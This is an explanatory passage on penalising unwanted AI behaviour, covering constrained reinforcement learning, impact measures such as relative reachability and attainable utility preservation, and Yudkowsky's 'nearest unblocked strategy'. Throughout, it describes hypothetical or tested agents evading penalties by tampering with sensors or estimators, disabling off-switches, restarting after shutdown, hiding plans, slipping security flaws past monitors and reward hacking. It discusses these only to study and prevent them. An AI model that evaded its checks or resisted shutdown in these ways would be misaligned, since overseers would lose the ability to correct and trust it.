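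Some philosophers still defend strict priorities, partly by letting agents ignore risks below a very small threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that an agent's choices would then depend on how someone describes the possibilities. For example, the agent might count a 1.2% risk of a leak but ignore the same risk when it is described as a 0.6% risk from the north tank and a 0.6% risk from the south tank. The agent would also be indifferent between two risks below the threshold, even if one were much smaller.

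A finite penalty can produce similar behaviour if it is large enough. With λ at ten billion, a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of a leak changes the expected penalty by 10 units, which equals the difference in value between rushing and careful work. A very large weight helps keep unexpectedly valuable plans from outweighing the penalty, but it also makes the agent's choices sensitive to tiny errors in its estimates of risk.

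### Setting a rate instead of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, designers set a limit on how often the event may happen instead of choosing λ themselves. The training algorithm then searches for a λ that meets the limit. It trains the system for a while, subtracting λ from the reward each time the event occurs, and measures how often the event occurred. It raises λ if the rate was above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the rate was below. A weight of this kind is called a Lagrange multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation".

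Suppose the factory's designers allow leaks on 1% of orders. With λ at zero, the agent rushes, leaks are too frequent and λ rises. Once λ passes 101, the agent works carefully, the leak rate drops below 1% and λ starts to fall. If the agent then finds the version of rushing that is worth 80, λ rises to about 303 and the leak rate returns to 1%. The designers do not have to change anything, because their limit is still 1%.

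However, this agent still rushes some orders. Its λ hovers around 101, and it rushes whenever λ drops below that value. Rushing exceeds the limit by 9 percentage points, while careful work is only 0.9 points below it, so λ rises ten times as fast as it falls. The agent therefore rushes about one order in eleven, which gives an average leak rate of exactly 1%. Customers whose orders it rushes still face a 10% risk of a leak.

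*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling in buildings, makes the same point about averages. It compares the method with one that checks each action before the system carries it out, and replaces any action that a model predicts would break the requirement. This second method gives control over individual steps, but only to the extent that the model is accurate.

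Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to choose penalty weights by hand. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while following up to three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and keep its energy from running out 99% of the time. For each rule they tried seven weights, from a tenth to ten times the main reward's scale.

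With only the marker rule, every weight produced a character that obeyed it, and many also reached the goal reliably. When the researchers added the lava rule, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights gave good results. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found a good combination, but each attempt required a full training run.

Roy and colleagues then stated the permitted rates and let the algorithm adjust the weights. This worked for each rule on its own. With five rules at once, the character obeyed them all but never learned to reach the goal. When the researchers also required it to reach the goal in 99% of attempts, it learned to do so while obeying all five rules. These runs were more than three times as long as those in the search by hand, so the comparison is not quite even. The method also worked with four rules on a much larger map.

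Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly in a simpler experiment. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 fixed weights they tried brought it within a percentage point of that target. When they used the same 20 numbers to set how fast λ adjusted, 15 of them did. The classifier that met the target by adjusting λ was right 84% of the time. Among the fixed-weight classifiers that met the requirement, the one closest to the target was right 74% of the time. Adjusting λ added about 5% to the training time. They concede that a fixed weight between two they tried might have worked.

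The algorithm can still fail to find a good weight. If λ changes too slowly, the system keeps breaking the rule in the meantime. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on walking robots, suggests this as one reason for violations during training. If λ changes too quickly, the system can become overcautious or swing back and forth. Roy and colleagues also gave their character a rule it could not follow, never to touch the ground. The weight on that rule kept growing until the character's performance collapsed. Limiting each weight to a share of a fixed total prevented the collapse.

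Stating a rate also does not change the agent's reasons. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for any fixed λ, the constrained problem reduces to an ordinary problem with a penalty. The factory agent still values rushing at 60, and still rushes when the penalty is low enough. If the designers stop adjusting λ after training, a more valuable plan can still outweigh the penalty. A system that meets a requirement on its training data may also break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

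The designers must still decide which event to count. This was easy in Roy's game, because the simulator reported whenever the character stood in lava. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) proves that a cap on its measured cost guarantees a minimum level of performance on the true goal. But its designers knew exactly how the measured goal differed from the true one, because they had built that difference into the simulation.

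The designers of the bank-run forecaster might allow runs at no more than 5% of banks. But 25% of banks suffer runs even when the forecaster reports no risk, so it can never meet that limit. The algorithm would keep raising λ, and the forecaster would report no risk for every bank. The designers presumably meant to limit only the runs that the forecasts cause, but to do that they would need a way to tell those runs from the ones that would have happened anyway.

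## Which outcome is penalised: the difficulty of naming it

A penalty applies only to events that match its predicate, the test for what counts as the unwanted outcome. Suppose the designers score an AI at a clinic on how happy its patients report being, and subtract λ whenever "the AI gives people drugs". A nurse would know what the designers meant, but the AI searches many plans for the one with the highest score, and that may well be a plan the definition wrongly leaves out.

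Search can magnify a small error in the predicate. Suppose the AI can choose among 1,000 plans. Nine hundred involve ordinary care and are worth 50 each, and the other hundred involve drugging patients and are worth 90 each. With λ at 60, a drugging plan that the predicate detects scores 30. The predicate detects 99 of the hundred, and the one it misses still scores 90. The AI would pick that plan one time in a thousand if it chose at random, but it chooses the highest score, so it picks that plan every time. Raising λ would not help, since the penalty never applies to that plan.

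### How broad the definition is

If "drugs" means heroin, the penalty doesn't cover morphine, and the designers would have to keep adding substances to the definition. A broader definition, such as any substance that changes how the body works, would also cover insulin and give the AI a reason to withhold it from diabetic patients. The designers could exempt whatever a doctor prescribes, but the AI would then gain by persuading doctors to prescribe morphine.

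Another option is to define the event by its consequences, whatever the means. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) did this for AI office assistants in *Small agents should know what their tools do*. They built a simulated office with 18 tools and labelled each tool by its effect. An effect is destructive if nobody can undo it, because it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email therefore counts as destructive, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox. A single rule, to ask the user before any destructive action, can then cover both a calendar and an online shop.

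Small language models trained in this office learned the rule for its tools but only partly followed it with unfamiliar ones. Models that had never seen the labels associated asking with particular tool names, and adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Labels also require designers to examine every tool beforehand, and the clinic's AI might drug its patients through a tool that seems harmless, such as the one for ordering lunch.

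### The event, the sensor and the estimate

The designers must also decide whether the predicate refers to the drugging itself, to a measurement of it, or to the AI's own estimate of it. If they penalise positive blood tests, the AI can drug a patient and swap the sample. Even if the swap lowers utility by 5 units, the plan yields 85, compared with 50 for ordinary care.

Penalising an estimate creates a similar opening. Armstrong (2015), in *Consistent Plato*, considered an AI with the utility

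v = u − R(P)

As before, u is the task and R is the penalty on impact. Here the penalty depends on P, a probability estimator that represents the judgement of a much more capable AI. The agent itself uses a weaker estimator, P′.

The agent could lower this penalty without behaving any better. If P is a program stored on a computer, the agent can replace it with another program, Q, that gives a lower penalty. If P is just P′ with more time to run, sabotaging P might also make the agent's own predictions worse, but the agent might accept that, or introduce faults that affect only P. Even if the agent can't alter P, it still relies on its own estimate of what P would output. It could improve its predictions about the task without improving its predictions about the penalty, until it was clever enough to evade the penalty.

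Armstrong suggests treating P and P′ as approximations to one ideal calculation, which nobody can rewrite. The agent would then benefit from a change to the estimator only if it made the estimate of the penalty more accurate, not if it merely lowered the estimate. He calls the idea somewhat underdeveloped. In their paper on low impact, Armstrong and Levinstein similarly warn against defining an estimator as "the output of that box over there", because someone can always alter the box.

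At the clinic, this advice favours penalising the drugging itself. A planning agent would use its present world model to predict heroin in the patient's blood, whatever a swapped sample or a rewritten estimator later showed, so it would gain nothing by tampering. A penalty in training, however, always applies to a measurement instead, because the training program can subtract points only for events that a sensor, a person or another program has recorded.

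### Who caused the event

Suppose doctors also give drugs to 40 of the clinic's patients a day. If the penalty applies whoever gives the drug, the AI can avoid 2,400 units of penalty a day by stopping the doctors. If the penalty covers only the AI's own acts, the AI can persuade a nurse to give the drugs instead. Alex Turner describes this dilemma in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent penalised for everyone's effects has a reason to stop other people from acting, which Turner calls clinginess. If it is penalised only for its own effects, it has a reason to get other people to do "its dirty work".

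A compromise is to penalise only events that would not have happened without the AI. This requires predicting what would have happened, and it can still give odd results. If a dealer was going to sell heroin to a patient that evening, the AI could supply the same dose that afternoon without penalty.

The compromise does little to improve the bank-run forecaster. If its designers exempt the quarter of banks that would suffer runs anyway and penalise only the additional runs, the same report still scores best, because the forecaster can't change that background rate. A limit of 5% on the additional runs wouldn't make it honest either, because the honest forecast of 62.5% raises the risk by 37.5 percentage points.

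Several AIs can also do harm together, since, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, their combined impact might be large even if each has a small one. They propose making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they describe this as a patch for one problem and have no proof that no other problems remain.

### When the event counts

A predicate also needs a time limit. If the designers check for drugs only while patients are at the clinic, the AI can arrange a delivery for the day after they leave. Turner lists this kind of delay among the ways an agent might get around his proposed measure.

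If the designers check for addiction over the rest of a patient's life, they create the opposite problem. A painkiller after surgery might slightly raise the chance of addiction decades later, and so might many of the AI's other actions. Its world model probably cannot predict such distant effects well enough to choose between plans. The designers could give later events less weight, but if the weight falls by 1% a day, an addiction that begins in a year counts for about a fortieth of one that begins now, so the AI would prefer drugs whose harm comes later.

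### Concepts that change with the world model

Even a good definition can lose its meaning when the AI's world model changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states a model contains. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are good.

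The clinic's AI would have this problem if it replaced a model containing "drugs" and "food" with one containing only molecules and their effects on cells. In the new model, morphine, coffee and chocolate might differ only in degree, and nothing would be labelled a drug.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever model the agent uses. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate whatever produces the readings. He proposes instead to translate the goal with a function φ that turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over the states of the old one, and to apply the original utility function to the result. A good φ makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action does and what the agent will observe.

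He tested this on a simulated agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation from ten runs matched the new right-hand end to the old one, so the agent would still go there. The translation matched the new middle cell to each of the two old middle cells with a probability of about one half. If the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would have been worth about half as much as the goal.

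A translated penalty could be halved in the same way. If the new model's category for strong coffee matched the old categories "drug" and "food" equally well, the penalty for serving it would be λ/2, whether or not the designers wanted this. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

### Penalising change in general

An impact measure avoids naming the outcome by penalising change itself. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals:

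R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual state of the world and R_spec is the reward the designers specified. The baseline b is a state to compare s with, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure d measures how far apart the two states are. The designers no longer have to define "drugs", but they do have to choose b, d and λ.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never starts as their baseline. They make that world a real possibility by imagining that the start signal is sent through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't.

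Every act moves some atoms, so the comparison has to ignore trivial differences. They suggest describing each world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the full list of values, the penalty is

R = max over v of |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|

This measure is the largest change that starting the AI makes to the probability of any list of values. Because it compares probabilities, it doesn't count effects that nobody could have predicted. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, and the choice of fruit happens to decide a close election, the AI has not had a high impact by this measure.

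None of these quantities has to describe a harm or even be precisely defined. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing some of them. But an AI could drug the patients of one clinic without noticeably affecting Dhaka or Shanghai. Turner acknowledges that a safe impact measure might leave us with AIs that do small bad things instead of big ones.

Useful work also changes the world. For an AI that sends a message, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing the world in which the AI sent it with one in which a random generator produced the same message. The penalty then covers all of the AI's effects except those of the message's content, which they warn could still be very dangerous. A forecaster affects the world mainly through the content of its reports. If the penalty excludes that content, the bank-run forecaster incurs no penalty for falsely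 reporting that a run is certain. Including the content would penalise every forecast that people act on.

They also describe how AIs with little individual impact could do something important together. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each plans as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss whatever answer it gave. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can move around and discover that both are running.

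### Choosing a baseline

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested several baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

One baseline is the world's starting state. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The customer will eat the dish, an irreversible change. An agent penalised for differences from the starting state can gain by taking the dish off the belt. The clinic AI has the same incentive to stop doctors from prescribing.

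The inaction baseline is instead the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward. The baseline includes the broken vase, so saving it counts as a change. After collecting its reward, the agent can undo this change by putting the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

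To prevent offsetting, the stepwise inaction baseline compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives at most one penalty for saving the vase, and cannot reduce it by putting the vase back. However, a comparison made straight after each action misses delayed effects, such as what happens to a vase after the agent puts it on a belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate how both worlds would develop if the agent did nothing further, and compare those futures.

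### Relative reachability

The deviation measure must then quantify how different two worlds are. One simple measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline, but this gives every irreversible act the same maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. They define it as

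d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x, and R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s. If we ignore how long it takes, R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach x and 0 if it cannot reach x.

Suppose a robot can stand in either of two places in a room with three vases, each intact or broken. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. If the robot breaks one vase, it can reach only 8 of them, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can reach only 2, so the penalty is 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001.

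The experiments included a gridworld where a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can move it back. An agent without a penalty took the shortest route, as did every agent whose penalty measured only the difficulty of returning to the baseline. Agents with relative reachability behaved as follows when the measure gave less weight to states that take longer to reach:

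| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Removes the dish | Saves the vase | Takes the safe route |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Takes the safe route |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Saves the vase | Takes the safe route |

The stepwise inaction baseline worked in all three cases, but the researchers chose the penalty weights using information that real designers would lack. For each combination of measure and baseline, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that led to the best behaviour, as judged by a hidden score that represented what the designers truly wanted. Designers who had such a score could train the agent on it directly.

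Relative reachability also requires a list of possible states and a way to predict which of them the agent could reach from each. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside simple gridworlds. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about more, but someone would then have to specify those states.

### Attainable utility preservation

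Turner's proposal, attainable utility preservation, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent does not pursue but uses as a yardstick. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the penalty for action a in state s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary goal i the agent could achieve after taking action a, and a₀ is a baseline action, usually doing nothing. The designers divide the sum by a scale, such as the total the agent could achieve after a₀, and multiply the result by λ.

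Suppose the clinic's AI has two auxiliary goals, delivering meals and restocking shelves, and could score 6 and 4 on them if it did nothing now. Losing the key to the storeroom might leave its meals score at 6 but reduce its shelves score to 0, for a penalty of 4 before scaling. Stealing a master key might raise the scores to 9 and 7, for a penalty of 6. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it discourages the AI from acquiring power.

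Counting gains as well as losses can also keep an agent from resisting shutdown. An agent that expects to be switched off will achieve nothing more if it does nothing. Disabling the switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, and so would incur a large penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with an off-switch, using the inaction baseline. The agent disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility counted only losses, but not when they counted any change.

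Turner argues that the measure needs no list of harms. He conjectures that even a random set of auxiliary goals might work for an advanced AI, because power helps with almost any goal. He also identifies several ways an agent could cheat, such as building a device that shows it whatever observations keep its attainable utilities unchanged, or hiding its plans so that people don't react to them. He proposes rejecting any step that does not bring the agent closer to its main goal, and expects this to catch such tricks, but does not prove that it would.

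The measure is based on what the agent can achieve, which may not reflect what people can. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and a related method protect the agent's own options. The clinic's AI might be able to deliver meals and restock shelves just as well after drugging its patients. Turner considered measuring what people could achieve, but found it complicated and thought that measuring the agent's own abilities gave better behaviour.

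### Objections, and some recent answers

Inaction can be a poor baseline because doing nothing can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noted that on a winding road, an AI judged against this baseline would also escape a penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A better baseline might be handing control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy's comparison concerns how well the agent performs, so designers would have to adapt it to measure impact.

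An agent can also be right to undo its own changes. In another example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and the wind from the open door will knock over a vase. The stepwise inaction baseline penalises the agent once, for opening the door, so closing it afterwards earns no credit. Lindner and colleagues want an agent to undo such side effects without undoing the purpose of its task, and suggest using a causal diagram to tell the two apart. This would be easiest for tasks with a clear end point.

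The comparison with inaction also causes trouble in planning. Lindner and colleagues explain that if the measure assumes the agent will stop after its current action, an agent that jumps gets no credit for its plan to land. In one of Turner's gridworlds, an agent that had to cross a dog's path waited until near the end of its plan, because standing still in the dog's way would have incurred a penalty.

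In a chaotic world, almost any action leads to a very different future. The agent will then do nothing unless λ is small, and a small λ may permit serious harm. Lindner and colleagues think that comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein suggested, could help, but in 2021 they knew of no working version.

Their most basic objection is that we cannot judge whether a change is bad from its size alone. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes more waste, all of it harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because raising it just brings the plant closer to shutting down. The same penalty could also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if that cost nothing.

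*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) tries to avoid penalising good changes by penalising only negative effects, measured against the stepwise inaction baseline. The AI must then estimate which states are better. In the gridworld tests with the inaction baseline, penalising gains as well as losses kept agents from disabling the off-switch, and penalising only negative effects removes that safeguard.

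Most impact measures also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of the world, so *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) judged them limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) removes this assumption by averaging each auxiliary goal over the states the agent thinks possible. Its penalty ranks below obedience, access to the off-switch and honesty, but above the task. The designers still have to supply the auxiliary goals, and the AI may have to learn parts of its utility function from data. In the one-step version, the baseline also assumes that nothing changes when the agent does nothing, which would not be true in the sushi restaurant.

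Overman and Bayati came closer to a practical system. They replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from other AI models, and adjusted λ automatically to meet a chosen rate of harm. They tested this on 300 real software problems. For each, an AI wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort, and in about half the cases the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models scored each solution for anything suspicious. A solution's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of the least thorough solution, which served as the baseline.

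With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed solution for 5.0% of the problems, compared with 55.0% when it ignored the penalty. It solved 14.3% of the problems, about half the 29.0% it solved without the penalty, and it solved 12.0% when it always chose the baseline.

This method requires some of the naming that impact measures were meant to avoid. The baseline was safe because the researchers did not ask for a flaw in it. To adjust λ, the system also had to check after each choice whether the solution contained a flaw, which requires a definition of a flaw and a reliable way to detect one. At the clinic, it would have to detect which patients the AI had drugged. Because λ rises only after a harm occurs, Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

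## Why penalising one strategy can lead to a similar one

If the clinic's designers find the drugging plan that their predicate missed, they can add it to the definition. The AI will then take the plan with the next highest score, which the predicate may also miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described this problem in Arbital's entry on the "nearest unblocked strategy", the option most like a penalised one that escapes the penalty and serves the same goal. He argued that designers who block one plan at a time should expect the problem to return whenever the AI becomes more capable.

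### From heroin to altered brains

In Yudkowsky's story, programmers penalise an AI for giving people heroin. The AI's goal is human happiness, defined by the state of people's brains. At first it tells jokes, organises files and helps landladies take out the garbage. It comes up with giving people heroin only after the programmers have made it more capable.

After the penalty on heroin, the AI switches to cocaine, so the programmers penalise the other banned drugs too. It then considers inventing a drug that isn't on their list. After some work, they define a category covering any psychoactive drug the AI forces on people. The AI plans to build a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. The programmers widen the penalty each time, taking care not to give the AI a reason to close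 psychiatric hospitals. The AI finally goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. But it keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

Heroin scored well because it floods the brain with pleasure, and anything else that does so will score almost as well. So the replacement tends to resemble the original, even though the AI in this story isn't trying to defy its programmers. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end harmlessly if the AI kept checking new plans with people and let them correct it, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

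The argument has three premises. The AI searches for whatever serves its goal, so it keeps searching after the designers block one option. There are too many options for anyone to list all the substitutes. And the designers cannot state exactly what they value, so they cannot simply give the AI the right goal.

People sometimes behave this way too. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a similar one that barely complies with the law. Yudkowsky mentions this as a sign that the pattern occurs in practice, though he considers people a poor analogy for an algorithm.

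Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame, is a closer precedent. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko's fleet used warships for this, and they swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to slow the swaps down. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One loophole made it useful for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't make the fleet less agile. That trick served the same goal as the swaps but did not much resemble them, so the strategy that replaces a penalised one may be harder to foresee than the word "nearest" suggests.

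### Four patches and a fifth strategy

Suppose the clinic's AI has five ways to raise the happiness its patients report. Giving them heroin is worth 100, cocaine 98, paying nurses to give them heroin 97, and advertising heroin to them 96. Ordinary care, which the designers want, is worth 20. The designers penalise the unwanted strategies one at a time, by 100 each.

| Strategies penalised | Heroin | Cocaine | Paying nurses | Advertising | Ordinary care | The AI's choice |
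|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 20 | Heroin |
| One | 0 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 20 | Cocaine |
| Two | 0 | −2 | 97 | 96 | 20 | Paying nurses |
| Three | 0 | −2 | −3 | 96 | 20 | Advertising |
| Four | 0 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 20 | Ordinary care |

The first three patches reduce the utility the AI can achieve by only 4 units in total, and patients still end up on drugs. The fourth reduces it by 76 units, and the AI switches to ordinary care. If the AI then becomes able to alter brains, and this yields 110 units, it will do that instead.

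A larger λ would not change any of these choices, which depend on how many unlisted strategies are worth more than ordinary care. If cocaine and the other substitutes had been worth 15 or less, penalising heroin alone would have been enough, at least until the AI discovered how to alter brains.

### Why good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence

After the fourth patch, the AI behaves exactly as it would if it cared about its patients, or if the list of penalties were complete. The designers cannot distinguish either case from the real one, in which the AI hasn't found the next strategy yet.

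How much designers learn from an AI's good behaviour in testing depends on how likely the AI was to exploit a gap in their list of penalties if there was one. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the list is complete, and a 10% chance that the AI would exploit a gap during testing if it isn't. If the AI exploits none, the probability that the list is complete rises only to about 53%. Had the chance of exploiting a gap been 90%, the same result would raise the probability to about 91%. Even then, the test covers only the strategies available to the AI they tested.

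Arbital's *Patch resistance* warns that anything designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. Its example is a shutdown button. The designers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. They subtract a million points if the AI deletes or blocks the function, so it lets the shutdown happen but writes another function that restarts it. They penalise running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a second agent to pursue the goal while it is off. After each patch, the AI would have passed a test that only checked whether it shut down.

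Commercial pressure makes this worse, because a company that needs a working product today has a reason to stop patching once the visible problems disappear. Yudkowsky worries that such products will not stay safe as they become more capable.

### Does the AI have to search?

The premise about search also applies to systems that don't calculate expected utility. Yudkowsky imagines a weak chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its programmers forbid that move, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same reason. Training can also act as the search, since a learning algorithm shifts a system towards whatever behaviour still earns reward.

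A system that only imitates people is less prone to this problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts objectives that score outcomes with objectives that score actions directly, such as by how closely they match what humans do. An AI that copied good doctors would have little reason to look for a substitute for heroin. But designers want advanced AI partly to do things that nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, and by scoring outcomes they can reward a cure without knowing how to find one.

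Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that nobody was likely to build the AI in the story. He thought a system that maximises something, minus an ad hoc penalty for some bad solutions, looked "totally doomed". He argued that designers who want something they cannot define explicitly need a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He read the story as a case against maximising explicit definitions at all, and thought researchers who dismissed the problem might expect to use other designs.

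Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might disagree about whether advanced AIs will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano had proposed agents that take whichever action an overseer would approve of most. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to be maximisers once someone worked out the design in detail. For example, a clinic AI that searched for the treatment its overseer would rate highest might find one that looked good to the overseer but wasn't.

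Some developers combine a learned objective with ad hoc penalties. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) that adding penalties during training improved a counselling model, but retraining its reward model on known exploits mostly led to different exploits. Christiano's prediction about what reasonable people would build therefore doesn't hold for training, though it may still hold for AIs that plan with an explicit goal.

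### Domains that designers can cover completely

In tic-tac-toe, designers can list every substitute for a penalised move. The centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each edge square on two. If designers penalise playing in the centre, they can confirm that none of the other eight squares lies on as many lines. There are fewer than 20,000 ways to fill the nine squares with noughts, crosses or blanks, so a computer can check them all.

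In medicine, by contrast, we have one word, "poisonous", for molecules that have no simple chemical description. Yudkowsky argues that a word like this compresses an extremely complicated region into a single scale. An instruction to avoid poisonous molecules therefore feels simple to us, even though a programmer describing the region molecule by molecule would need an enormous number of clauses.

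He concludes that designers should let an AI choose only from kinds of strategy they have approved, rather than from every strategy they haven't forbidden. The clinic could allow only certain treatments, at certain doses. A new drug would then be off limits until somebody approved it, even if nobody had thought to ban it. However, the AI could not use a better treatment of its own invention without asking, and the designers would have to describe the approved treatments well enough that the AI couldn't misuse them.

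### Learning the rule behind the patches

Chess has too many positions for anyone to list every good move, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define winning exactly. The designers of the clinic's AI have no exact definition of a good outcome. If they replace smiles with pleasure as the goal, the AI proposes heroin. If they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the brain produce opiates. If they ask for events that naturally cause happiness, it proposes putting everyone in a simulation.

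*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a robot's reward function to a contract between people, since neither can cover every situation. It urges researchers to treat these gaps as fundamental, not merely as the result of bad engineering. Human workers fill many of the gaps in their contracts by considering what their community regards as wrong, so a nurse's contract, for example, does not need to forbid misusing heroin. The paper argues that AIs will need some way to do the same.

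Replacing a list of exceptions with a better representation has worked before. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless an earthquake has just set it off. According to Arbital, early AI researchers tried to express this kind of reasoning in formal logic and kept having to add special cases. Causal models, which represent burglars and earthquakes as separate causes of the alarm, made the special cases unnecessary.

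Armstrong asked whether an AI could infer such a general rule from the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one, and they add a patch for each. The robot might infer from the three patches that it shouldn't break vases of any colour. Even the first patch requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise white vases in any room and any light. Armstrong hoped that an AI could generalise much more widely, but he also asked how to stop it from simply learning to manipulate people.

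A learning system that favours simple rules would probably learn not to break vases of any colour, since that rule is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule that fits the patches could also be "avoid whatever the designers will notice", and a robot that learned this would hide the pieces. Some evidence suggests that penalties can discourage more than the specific behaviour they target. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties for detected cheating in training also reduced cheating on other benchmarks.

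### Language models understand the rule, but do they follow it?

Yudkowsky's story assumes programmers have to spell out each category. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise argued that a programmer who wanted an AI to promote happiness would have to define happiness in terms a programming language could express. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) argues that language models have overturned this assumption. They learn what "happiness" means from how people use the word, and they can usually tell which of several meanings a person intends. A current model asked to make patients happy would almost certainly recognise that heroin, secret payments to nurses and altered brains are not what was asked for, without a separate patch for each.

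Developers can also train models on principles written in plain English. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic uses to train Claude, developers write a list of these principles and the model uses them to generate its own training data. They don't have to define "harmless" in code, because the model already has a workable concept of it. This weakens the premise that designers cannot state what they value. They still cannot write out a full definition, but they may be able to refer to their values in words the model understands.

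Understanding a rule doesn't give an AI a reason to follow it. *alignment is proven tractable* itself says that learning from text teaches a model the word "happiness" but doesn't give it any particular values, which later training has to supply. If the clinic's AI chose its plans by a survey score, it could write an excellent essay on why doctors shouldn't drug patients to improve that score, and then drug them anyway.

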